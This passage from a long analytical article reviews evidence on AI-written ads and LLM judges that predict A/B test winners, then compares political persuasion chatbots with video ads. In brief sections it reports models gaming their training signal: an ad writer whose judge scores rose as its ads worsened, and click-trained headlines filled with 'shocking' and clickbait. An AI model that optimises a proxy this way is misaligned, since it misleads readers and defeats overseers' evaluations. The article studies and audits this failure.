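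Meta randomised whole advertisers, so the comparison is fair even though its algorithm chose who saw each ad. However, AdLlama's wording may have helped the algorithm find people likely to click, so the result does not isolate the wording's effect on a given reader.

Advertisers also influenced the result, because no suggestion could run unless an advertiser selected it. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 for the others, while the number of ads was about the same. Meta's researchers interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions more. If so, training on clicks also made its texts more appealing to advertisers, which is some evidence against a sharp conflict between human judgment and live performance. But the rejected suggestions never ran, so nobody knows whether the advertisers' choices raised or lowered the click-through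 rate.

The extra variations could have raised clicks by giving Meta's system more options to choose from. This effect was probably small, since the number of variations rose by less than a fifth. Meta's researchers suggest that future versions of the ad writer could consider how likely advertisers are to select a text, as well as how many clicks it gets.

### Whether clicks teach better than raters

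Meta's researchers say the results support training on real performance instead of relying only on raters' preferences. The test shows that reinforcement learning on clicks improved on imitation, but no advertisers received a writer trained on raters' preferences. Such a writer might have beaten the imitation model by as much or more.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of ads. One copy would learn from paid raters' choices of the better text in each pair, and the other would learn from the clicks. Meta already had millions of suitable pairs, so the main extra cost would have been the raters. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees, and the company has an interest in showing that its advertising data are valuable.

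Other evidence makes it plausible that training on clicks works better than training on ratings. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) found that a small model picked the headline with more clicks 53.7% of the time before they trained it on clicks and 86.5% of the time afterward. However, they tested prediction rather than writing, and the original model had not been trained on ratings. In *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and management science, describes a live test in which ad images from an AI system drew more clicks than those from human designers or from a model optimised only for aesthetics. Aesthetics alone were evidently not the best target, but raters can judge other qualities too.

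The test also did not compare AdLlama with professional copywriters. There is some evidence that training on live results can produce text that outperforms human writing. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model on A/B tests of email subject lines, and the model's subject lines drew a higher click-through rate than human-written ones.

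### What a writer learns from clicks

Exaggerating may be the simplest way to get a click. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a seminar abstract from the business school CEIBS, describes a model that researchers trained on A/B tests of headlines. The training raised the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, made the language more hyperbolic, and narrowed the vocabulary. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir's 2026 presentation of this line of research, reports that standard training made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times more common.

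A single "shocking" headline may well attract more readers. But the A/B tests compared headlines when few of them used the word, so they provide little information about a website where almost half do. Readers who find the articles are not shocking may also stop clicking, and a test that counts clicks on one headline will not measure this.

To fix this, the researchers gave the model explanations of why people engage with a headline, such as curiosity about missing information, after checking those explanations against the A/B data. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from standard training 31.5% of the time. This preference shows that the headlines were more appealing to read, but panels have proved unreliable at predicting whether such headlines would also draw more clicks.

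These studies do not show that AdLlama writes clickbait. Its training penalized drift from the original model and was stopped early, which both discourage extreme wording, and advertisers could reject text that embarrassed them. But the main outcome was clicks, which cannot show whether a gain came from better information or from exaggeration. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which used simulated audiences, warns that a model can adopt tactics that raise engagement but make its writing less truthful.

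Ads can attract more clicks without bringing in worse customers. *AI in disguise*, a study by researchers from Columbia University and the advertising company Taboola, compared AI-generated and human-made images from the same advertiser, campaign and day. According to BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*, the AI images raised click-through rates without reducing conversions, which are purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. The study was not a randomised trial, because advertisers had chosen which images to make with AI, and it covered images rather than text.

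### Field trials that counted sales

Developers could train their models on purchases directly, but purchases are rare. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) describes an attempt at this with a model that selects ads for Pinterest users. Training on conversions was unstable because there were so few, and the developers got the best balance from clicks weighted by how long the user stayed. *RELATE* (2026), a system for writing ads, combines predicted conversions with measures of quality and diversity in a single reward.

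The same scarcity makes sales hard to use as a trial's outcome. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed trials that a large online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. Three of the trials tested AI-written text. The intervals below were calculated from the published standard errors.

| AI-written text | Compared with | Participants | Change in sales | 95% interval |
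|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions, added to any existing ones | Existing descriptions, or none | 4.8 million shoppers | +2.1% | about 0.5% to 3.7% |
| Push messages on phones | Messages written by staff | 13.7 million shoppers | +1.6% | about −5% to 8% |
| Titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5% | about −12% to 3% |

The product descriptions clearly increased sales, but nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no text before. Much of the gain may therefore have come from having a description at all. Similarly, the retailer's pre-sale chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic reply telling shoppers that customer service was unavailable.

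The trial of push messages included 13.7 million shoppers but could not show whether the messages increased revenue, because only about 0.16% of shoppers bought anything that day and the amounts they spent varied widely. The share who made a purchase rose by 3.0% in relative terms, which was unlikely to be chance. Buyers also returned 11.4% fewer of their orders, so there is no sign that the messages pushed people into purchases they regretted.

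The trial probably understates the potential effect of the AI-written messages, because only about 40% of the shoppers in the AI group received them. But the trial doesn't isolate the quality of the writing. Staff had written about 2,000 messages for everyone, while the AI produced nearly 2.7 million variants, so shoppers could get a message that suited them better even if no single text was more persuasive than the staff's.

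The AI-written titles on Google received fewer views and clicks than the sellers' titles. Fang and colleagues suspect that the AI left out keywords that shoppers search for. That would have lowered the ads' quality scores and made them lose more of Google's auctions, so fewer shoppers would have seen them. The retailer had not trained the model on ads, and newer models may avoid the mistake. A panel reading the titles side by side would probably have missed the problem, because a title can read more smoothly but match searches less well.

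### Review before launch at Amazon

Companies also have people and LLM judges review AI-written ads before they run. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque et al., 2025) describes how Amazon did this for ads on a major search engine. A version of Anthropic's Claude wrote headlines and descriptions for 10,000 search terms, using information about the products each search would bring up on Amazon's website.

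Human reviewers accepted 97.2% of the 150,000 texts and rejected the rest mainly for being irrelevant, too specific or exaggerated. An LLM judge, combined with automatic checks for forbidden words and similar faults, matched the reviewers' decisions on 89.6% of texts. Accepting every text would have matched them on 97.2%. The automated system caught about 45% of the texts that the reviewers rejected. It also rejected texts that the reviewers had accepted, and these made up 8.9% of all texts.

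The reviewers also made mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of their decisions and found errors in 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections. If these rates held for all the texts, the reviewers accepted more unsuitable texts than they rejected.

Amazon then compared the AI-written ads with its standard templates, such as "Come Find Your Favorite" followed by the search term. It had already run a smaller live test with an earlier version of the system, whose texts reviewers rejected far more often.

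| | Earlier test (3,000 search terms) | Later test (10,000 search terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts rejected by human reviewers | 15% | 2.8% |
| Change in click-through rate, mobile | +1.21 points (p = 0.055) | +0.04 points (p = 0.23) |
| Change in click-through rate, desktop | +0.38 points (p = 0.27) | +0.24 points (p = 0.11) |
| Change in number of clicks | – | +8% mobile, +9% desktop |
| Change in times shown | – | +8% mobile, +12% desktop |

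None of the changes in click-through rate was statistically significant. According to the paper's summary, the rate rose by up to 9%, but in the detailed results that figure is the increase in the number of clicks. Clicks rose mainly because the search engine showed the ads more often.

The texts that did better in review did not increase click-through rate more. This is weak evidence against the reviewers, since the two tests used different sets of search terms and the larger gain in the earlier test could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues do not report whether individual ads with better reviews got more clicks. With 97% of texts accepted, a pass-or-fail review could do little to separate good ads from very good ones.

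The review was meant to check whether a text was relevant, accurate and within Amazon's rules, which protects the company from embarrassment. For example, an early version of the system wrote about ice hockey for people searching for "Stanley Cup", when many of them wanted a popular drinking cup. A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake without being able to predict clicks.

Based on advice from the search engine and the results of the earlier test, Amazon added more calls to action, such as "Buy Now", and repeated the search term in the ad. The search engine showed the revised ads more often than the templates. The online retailer's AI-written titles had no such tailoring and got fewer views than the sellers' own. Wording seems to have affected how often an ad appeared in both trials, but Amazon did not ask its reviewers or its LLM judge to predict this.

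## Headlines, AI judges and the statistics of prediction

Amazon's two live tests were too few to show whether ads that do better in review also get more clicks. Answering that takes many live tests of text that someone scored before launch. Upworthy, an American website known for headlines that made people want to click, ran enough tests to try this, with 32,487 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published them as *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Visitors reading one article saw a sidebar promoting another, and the website randomly chose the headline and image each visitor saw.

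*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces a typical headline test. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 showings. A headline that credited Yoko Ono with protecting New York from gas fracking got 34 from 2,734, more than twice the rate. When Ye and colleagues gave people pairs of headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which was catchier, the answers were not significantly better than guessing.

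People wrote all of these headlines, so researchers can use the archive to test AI as a judge of persuasive text but not as a writer. According to Matias and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2024), a caching problem probably stopped the website from assigning headlines at random between June 2013 and January 2014, which may have affected 7,004 experiments. Recent analyses usually leave that period out.

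### What a score has to predict

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Spotify researcher Mårten Schultzberg (2026) works out the conditions a score must meet before a company can rely on it instead of an A/B test. The paper is about changes to products that use language models, but the reasoning applies equally to a new headline. Each change has a true effect on the score and a true effect on what users do. Trial-level surrogacy means that the effect on the score predicts the effect on users across many comparable changes. R² measures the strength of this surrogacy as the share of the variation in effects on users that the effects on the score account for.

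Developers usually check their judges in other ways. The table adapts Schultzberg's four kinds of evidence to headlines.

| Evidence | What it compares | What a publisher could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with human raters | Single texts | Whether the judge can replace a rater panel |
| The judge ranks AI models as people do | Whole models | Which model people prefer overall |
| Scores go with clicks within one test | Readers | Which readers are likely to click |
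| Changes in score go with changes in clicks across tests | Headlines | Whether a new headline is likely to get more clicks |

An LLM judge that matches human raters perfectly will also make all of their mistakes, so it will not be able to predict clicks if they cannot.

A correlation among readers within one experiment has a different weakness, which O'Keefe found in research on health messages. Schultzberg proves that it can be as strong as you like without any trial-level surrogacy, meaning that effects on ratings don't predict effects on behaviour from one trial to the next. Suppose every new headline raises readers' interest by one or two points, and that a reader's interest fully explains how the headline affected their clicking. In half of the tests, interested readers click more, and in the other half they click less, perhaps because the headline has already told them what they wanted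 to know. Interest then explains behaviour within every test, but a rise in interest doesn't predict whether the next headline will gain or lose clicks. Conversely, average interest and average clicks may rise by exactly the same amount in every test, even though individual ratings are too erratic to explain who clicks.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Nobody observes the two true effects directly. A judge scores a limited number of texts, and an A/B test reaches a limited number of people, so each measured effect is the true effect plus some noise. Noise weakens the relationship that a company sees in its records:

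observed R² = true R² × reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome

Reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, including noise. Schultzberg's example is a customer-service chatbot. Across changes to the chatbot, the true effect on the judge's score has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, so the score's reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effect on the share of problems solved has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the outcome's reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will see an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

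Most of the lost strength comes from chance variation in the A/B tests, which made some good changes look harmful and some bad ones look good. The judge could not have predicted this variation, but it still counts as the judge's error in the comparison. Collecting more tests of the same size does not help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.24 more precise.

A company that knows its standard errors can correct for this by subtracting the noise variance from each measure's variance before calculating R². Schultzberg simulated the correction with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measures. The uncorrected R² averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53, although a single corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17. Google researchers had removed noise in a similar way in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), and found that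 the best short-term substitute for a long-term outcome depends on the size of the planned experiment.

The correction can also overestimate R². If a company scores the same customer conversations it uses to measure the outcome, a run of easy customers will improve both the scores and the measured outcome. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the noise in the two measurements raised the estimated R² to 0.86 when the true value was 0.60.

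Noise of this kind averages out over enough texts, but a judge's bias against one version does not. Suppose that 63% of the old chatbot's replies are good and 65% of the new one's are. The judge wrongly approves 5% of bad replies from either chatbot. It approves 90% of the old chatbot's good replies but only 87% of the new one's, because it is biased against the new style. It will then approve 58.55% of the old replies and 58.30% of the new ones, showing a small decline even though the new chatbot is better. Scoring more replies would make these estimates more precise without removing the bias. A bias in favour of a style is just as damaging, so there is reason for caution when a model such as GPT-4o helps to choose among ads that it partly wrote. People can detect the problem by labelling a sample of texts from both versions and checking how often the judge errs on each.

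### When to launch without a test

Even a high R² does not determine whether a company should launch a particular change. Schultzberg's rule bases that decision on the risk that the change's true effect has the wrong sign. The company launches the change if the probability that it does no good is at most, say, 10%, rejects it if the probability that it would help is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

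In the chatbot example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points. Past tests imply that each further point on the score adds about 0.093 points to that share, after allowing for noise in the new score. A change that scores 2.94 points better than the old version should therefore raise the share by about 0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5) = 0.28 points. The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22. Zero is 1.28 standard deviations below the prediction, so under a normal distribution there is a 10% chance that the change lowers the share. This makes 2.94 points the smallest improvement at which the company should launch without a test. For a one-point improvement, the chance of lowering the share would be about one in three. The company should reject changes that score more than 3.02 points worse.

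With a true R² of 0.6, this rule launches 14% of changes, rejects 6%, and sends the other 80% to A/B tests. With an R² of 0.3, it would decide only 3% of cases without a test. Even with an R² of 0.9, it would decide only 43%, so most changes would still need a live test.

The calculation assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution and that the next change resembles past ones. Mixing different kinds of change can make a useless score look excellent. Suppose that small edits lower both the score and the outcome by three points on average, that complete rewrites raise both by three, and that within each kind the two effects vary independently with a standard deviation of one. The R² is zero within each kind but 0.81 when the company pools them, because the score only separates rewrites from edits, which the company can already do without it. The ratings that put *The Real Cost* films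 above plain text had a similar limitation.

### The result for headlines

Schultzberg applied the method to two headlines from each of 183 Upworthy tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to force a click. The differences in score had a reliability of 0.93 and the differences in click-through rate had a reliability of 0.74, so noise would have reduced the observed R² to about 68% of its true value.

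The corrected R² was 0.023. Given the number of tests, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.10, so the scores did not detectably predict clicks and cannot have predicted them well. Schultzberg also sorted the headlines into ten kinds by the first feature that the new headline added or dropped. No kind showed a clear relationship between scores and clicks either, though each had only 9 to 27 tests. Under the rule with a 10% risk, a headline needed to score 134 points better than its rival to go live untested. The scale has only 100 points, so every headline went to an A/B test.

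Schultzberg partly tested the wrong question, asking the judge about informativeness but comparing its answers with clicks, which Upworthy's writers often pursued by withholding information. The relationship between informativeness and clicks might also cancel out across tests. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) analysed 8,977 of Upworthy's tests using a measure of how concrete each headline's words were. More concrete headlines got more clicks when the other headlines in the test were vague, and fewer when the others were already concrete. Concreteness is not quite the same as informativeness, but if both work this way, a higher score on either will predict more clicks in some tests and fewer in others. The judge's failure is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge could predict clicks if asked about them.

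### Asking about clicks

Jung and An, who trained a small model on Upworthy's clicks, also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without training it on them. They gave it pairs of headlines for the same article and asked directly which had the higher click-through rate. It was right for 72.1% of 2,892 pairs, far better than guessing and better than people did in Ye and colleagues' survey, but a simple statistical classifier trained on past results reached about 75%. Another Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, still fell short of the classifier when shown the ten most similar pairs with their answers.

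The AI judges were weak on question headlines. On Upworthy, a headline with a question mark usually lost to one without. Opus gave the question mark less than half the weight it had in the real results, and the small model favored question headlines before it was trained.

These percentages overstate every method's accuracy, because Jung and An kept only the most clearly separated pair from each test and dropped tests without a significant difference. The trained model that was right on 86.5% of these pairs picked the best headline from a whole test, which had about four headlines on average, only 46% of the time. Part of that drop comes from choosing among more options, and part comes from tests in which the recorded winner won by chance.

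Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, examined whether a judge can predict the size of an effect. In 417 Upworthy tests that compared a question headline with a non-question headline, the question lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, the model that had rated informativeness, this time predicted click-through rates directly. It correctly predicted a drop, but of only 0.045 points, 39% of the real one. Persson and colleagues then used other tests to learn how the model's predictions relate to real click rates. Their two best corrections raised the estimated drop to between 0.072 and 0.079 points. They say this closes the gap, though more exactly the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. They also warn that checking such a correction for a new kind of message requires measuring how people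 respond to it.

Making an AI judge imitate a varied panel of people, as some developers do to improve it, can make its predictions worse. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, compared ten invented readers with one generic reader, collecting 30 scores per headline from each approach. In 188 tests with a clear winner, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the winning headline its top score 61.7% of the time as a generic reader and 42.0% as the panel. A Google model showed a similar gap. The panel did better on Reddit posts, whose titles nobody had randomised, so the gap may apply only to these personas and headlines.

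### High accuracy without any skill

An AI judge's accuracy means little unless we know how often each side wins. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Flash could predict the winners of A/B tests from screenshots of web pages. The tests came from the case library of an agency that helps websites sell more. Teams build new versions that they expect to win, and agencies like to publish their successes, so the new version had won 257 of the 337 tests with a recorded winner. A judge that always picked the new version would be right 76% of the time, but it would not help anyone decide whether to launch one. The same rule scores between 75% and 85% on collections of this kind.

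Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells predictions of this kind, and the study evaluates the company's own product. The agency's data are also confidential, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. However, Squoosh fixed its hypotheses and decision rules in advance and published results that weakened its case.

The AI judge voted 16 to 20 times on each test. Dooskin scored its predictions with Cohen's kappa, which removes the advantage of guessing the usual winner. Kappa is the judge's accuracy minus the accuracy expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement on chance. The accuracy expected by chance is what a judge would get by picking each side as often as this one did, but without looking at the pages. A kappa of 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect prediction.

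| Tests | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 330 tests | 0.141 | 0.034 to 0.248 |
| 150 tests with a statistically significant winner | 0.108 | −0.049 to 0.264 |
| Significant winner, and at least 80% of votes agreed | 0.311 | 0.025 to 0.555 |
| New tests on which all votes agreed (33 tests) | −0.100 | −0.200 to 0.000 |

The judge showed slight skill across all the tests, but 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a significant result. On the significant results alone, its skill could have been due to chance. The judge did better when at least 80% of its votes agreed, which happened in about half of all tests, and this was the only encouraging finding that also held for the significant results. Dooskin calls the finding exploratory because 80% was one of four cut-offs that the company tried after seeing the data.

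The last row comes from a confirmation test that Squoosh registered in advance, using 109 held-back tests. The votes were unanimous in 33 of them, and the judge was right in 25 of those, or 76%. But the new version had won 31. The judge picked the original page six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both of the original's wins. Chance agreement was 78%, so kappa was (0.76 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about −0.1.

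Dooskin fairly describes this as inconclusive, so the claim that the judge is reliable when confident remains unconfirmed. According to the plan, a reliable confirmation would need about 140 unanimous predictions. The original page won only two tests, and the result depends almost entirely on those. If the judge had got both right, kappa would have been about 0.34. The company also required unanimous votes this time, so it did not retest the 80% cut-off that had looked best.

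Using a larger model did not help. On 159 tests, the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.178 against 0.214 for Flash. The company had decided beforehand to call the two equivalent if they differed by less than 0.20, which is a generous margin because the judges' scores were themselves only about 0.2. The data do rule out a gain of more than about 0.08 from the larger model.

Squoosh also assembled a human panel of 15 practitioners who had each run A/B tests for at least two years. They judged 50 tests, and the original page had won half of them, so favouring the new version could not help the panel. They were right 48.5% of the time, and the majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. With so few tests, the majority's true accuracy could be from about 34% to 62%, so the panel may have had some skill, but not much.

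The practitioners agreed with one another far more than with the results (a kappa of 0.53 among themselves). Dooskin estimates that the 15 of them carried about as much information as two independent people, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The same was true of the model's 16 votes. Averaging a panel's predictions cancels out errors only if its members err in different ways. The political practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study, by contrast, disagreed about which ads would work and still predicted badly, so the level of agreement in a panel doesn't show whether it is right.

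Noise in test results can also limit how accurate predictions appear. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), who both work at Amazon, used a language model to simulate customers in 67 past marketing tests. The simulation correctly predicted whether the new version would do better or worse in 70% of the tests. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%. Many of the real effects were so small that repeating the same A/B test would have given the same direction only 69% of the time, so 70% is about as high as the data allow. But part of that score came from the simulator's tendency to predict improvements, and Hut and Masoero conclude that the agreement is not clear evidence of skill.

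### Checking a judge that has earned trust

Once a company relies on a judge that passes all these checks, it releases high-scoring changes without an A/B test, so it no longer learns whether high scores lead to good results. It still tests changes with middling scores, but a judge can remain accurate on those while failing on the highest-scoring ones. Failure at the top of the scale is also most likely if writers, or a model in training, learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. This happened with Meta's ad-writing model, whose scores kept rising as its ads got worse.

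Schultzberg simulated such a failure in the chatbot example. A company considered 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period onwards, a change's expected benefit to users shrank as its true effect on the score rose beyond two points, though only the very largest rises did harm on average. The company went on launching about 19 changes per period without a test. About 31% of them did harm, although the rule was supposed to keep the risk below 10%. Monitoring the A/B tests that were still running revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

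The remedy is to run an A/B test on a random sample of the changes that the judge has approved. When the simulated company did this for 40% of them, it discovered the failure in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four periods. The sample has to be random because staff would otherwise test the launches that worried them, and the results would not represent the rest. The company can compare the average result with the rule's forecast, which in this example is a gain of 0.38 points per launch.

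These audits need not delay a launch, because the new version goes live for most users while a small group keeps the old one for comparison. The share of launches a company has to audit depends mainly on how many changes the judge approves. A company that launches hundreds of changes a year can audit a small fraction and still collect enough results to notice a problem. One that launches only a few would have to audit most of them, but with so few launches, the judge wasn't saving it many tests anyway.

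## Political chatbots compared with campaign ads

Because ballots are secret, a campaign can't check an argument against votes the way a publisher can check a headline against clicks within hours. Most of the evidence on political chatbots therefore comes from survey experiments with paid participants, which can't show how many voters would talk to one without being paid.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

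In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A voter first receives a message, which means coming across it and paying attention, and then decides whether to accept it. A campaign's gain depends on both steps. If one voter in 100 talks to a chatbot, and the chatbot wins over one in ten of them, the campaign gains one voter for every 1,000 it approaches. An ad that everyone watches gains twice as many even if it wins over only one viewer in 500.

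A survey experiment ensures the first step by paying people to watch or chat. In such an experiment, this chatbot would appear 50 times as persuasive as the ad, although the ad would win more voters in the field. Chen and colleagues designed their 2025 study to estimate both steps. They measured acceptance in two survey experiments and ran small advertising campaigns to see how many people would agree to chat.

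### Chatbots and videos in the same survey

The two experiments had 10,417 participants in total. The first produced the results on college fees for undocumented immigrants described earlier. Besides the chatbot and placebo groups, it had a group that watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The video raised support by 0.35 points on the five-point index, and the gain was still 0.20 points five weeks later. Both effects almost exactly matched those of the chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot worked equally well whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a teacher named Nicole.

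Most political ads are much shorter than three minutes, so the second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of people who agreed with its position, relative to a placebo video.

| Position | Chatbot | Campaign ad |
|---|---|---|
| For lower college fees for undocumented immigrants | +20.3 | +19.1 |
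| Against a $15 minimum wage | +12.5 | +9.7 |
| For transgender people's choice of restroom | +6.0 | +9.8 |

The gap was statistically significant only on restrooms, where the ad did better. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the ads differed by 0.1 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues used the full five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no measure, the ads came out slightly ahead, by 0.06 points. Dropouts may also have made the chatbot look slightly more persuasive than it was. Between 1% and 3% of the people assigned to it never gave their final views, compared with almost nobody in the ad groups, and those who left may have been people who disliked its argument.

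### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated from these inputs that a campaign would pay $100 for each extra person it persuaded with YouTube video ads and between $48 and $74 with chatbots.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Showing one YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | Practitioners' estimate from the 2024 election |
| Video's effect in the survey after five weeks | 5 points | Measured |
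| Share of that effect that survives on YouTube | 1% | Assumed, from the lowest of 12 experts' guesses |
| One chat, through ordinary Meta ads | $3.68 | Measured |
| One chat, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | Measured |
| One chat, with a paid participant on Prolific | $2.39 | Calculated from known prices |
| Chatbot's effect in the survey after five weeks | 5 points | Measured |
| Share of that effect that survives outside the survey | 100% | Assumed |

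One per cent of five points is 0.05 points, or one person in every 2,000 viewers. Showing an ad 2,000 times at five cents each costs $100. For the chatbot, five points is one person in every 20 conversations. Twenty conversations cost $74 through ordinary Meta ads, $53 if the ads offer a dollar, and $48 on Prolific.

The term "persuaded voter" overstates the evidence, because nobody measured votes. The five points are roughly the average change in support across three questions about immigrants and college. The figure for ads comes from the three-minute video rather than the short campaign ads, because Chen and colleagues did not follow up the people who saw the short ads.

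The $100 estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that 1% of the video's effect survives. With the other inputs fixed, the cost is $1 divided by the surviving share, so the experts' median guess of 14% would give about $7. Their guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest because field trials have often found small effects and because practitioners tend to overestimate persuasion, as their forecasts of political messages showed. This choice is cautious about the effect of ads, but it makes chatbots look cheaper by comparison.

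The $74 estimate for chatbots includes no discount for weaker effects in the field. Some discount seems necessary, because Chen and colleagues found that people who arrived through Meta were less willing to engage than the survey participants. If a chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, the estimate would rise to about $526. The right discount is probably smaller, since someone who chooses to answer a chatbot is paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start.

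The prices also come from different times. The five-cent figure comes from the last months of a presidential election, when campaigns bid against one another for advertising space. Chen and colleagues bought their Meta ads in February and March 2025. Google's own figures for YouTube are $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings, not $50. At those prices, ads would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1% of the effect survived.

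### When fewer people agree to chat

The ordinary Meta campaign reached 14,523 accounts for $199.74. It produced 650 clicks and 55 conversations, so about one account in 264 talked to the chatbot. Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all of the total cost of $3.68 per conversation went to finding someone willing to talk. The next table keeps the spending and the five-point effect the same and changes only the number of people who agree to talk.

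| Conversations from $199.74 of ads | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 55 (the actual result) | $3.68 | $74 |
| 40 | $5.04 | $101 |
| 28 | $7.18 | $144 |
| 14 | $14.32 | $286 |

The chatbot would have lost its advantage over the $100 ads if about 40 people had agreed instead of 55. Chance alone could have lowered a count this small by nearly that much. A real campaign might also do worse than Chen and colleagues did, because they advertised as a university and people answer universities' surveys more readily than other organisations'.

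A "conversation" here means that the user wrote at least one message. In the surveys, the typical participant wrote four messages totaling about 90 to 100 words, and the five-point effect comes from conversations of that length. In the campaign that offered a dollar, 59% of the 248 participants wrote nothing to the chatbot, yet they received at least 66 of the 168 gift cards. Counting only the 73 people who wrote two or more messages as having had a conversation raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73.

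Chen and colleagues conclude that ads are much easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000. Their projection for Meta is higher, at 57,000 people if the paid campaign reached 130 million adults. However, it multiplies the behaviour of 73 people by more than 15,000. If 14% of the video's effect remained instead of 1%, the month on YouTube would persuade about 294,000 people.

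### Newer models against an ad

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, returned to the comparison with newer models and 19,145 participants. In August 2025 they tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the college-fee policy. The chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a short video raised it by 13.5 points. All four models beat the video, with effects ranging from 18.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 22.4 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

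The study also tested arguments against the $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page. The researchers instead took the ad's effect from their 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment lowered the ad's effect from 9.7 to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. That is a surprisingly large change for two groups that differed only slightly on the measured traits, so the immigration result deserves more weight.

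Chen and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that recent gains in AI capability have made the models substantially more persuasive. On immigration, the chatbots' effect was 20.3 points, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in the earlier study. On the minimum wage, the rise from 12.5 to 13.6 points could easily be chance. The immigration ad's effect, however, fell from 19.1 points to 13.5, a drop of about 2.4 times its standard error, so it probably isn't just noise. The participants or the political mood may have changed between March and August. The chatbots did beat the video ad among people randomly assigned to one or the other at the same time, but a different ad might have closed the gap.

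Another experiment in November 2025 tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, on 6,157 people. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view. The models moved between 12% and 19% of people to the other side, relative to a placebo group, but the experiment did not include an ad for comparison.

In the August result, a chatbot conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as the ad, whereas the earlier cost estimate treated them as equal. If chatbots' lasting effect rose from 5 points to 7.5, their cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to about $32–$49. If the ad's lasting effect fell by a third instead, its cost per persuaded voter would rise from $100 to $150. Neither adjustment is certain, because the 2026 study measured people's views only right after the conversation.

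The other inputs stay the same because the study did not test how many people would agree to chat, what it would cost to find them, or how much of a video's effect survives on YouTube. If 14% of that effect survives, which was the experts' median guess, ads would still cost only $7 to $11 per persuaded voter, well below the figure for the cheapest chatbot. A chatbot would have to become several times more persuasive to match that.

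### Conversations before real elections

Opinions about college fees may be easier to shift than a choice between presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could shift voters' preferences between candidates before three national elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of them, and then rated their preference again. The table shows the gap between people whose chatbots supported opposing candidates.

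| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
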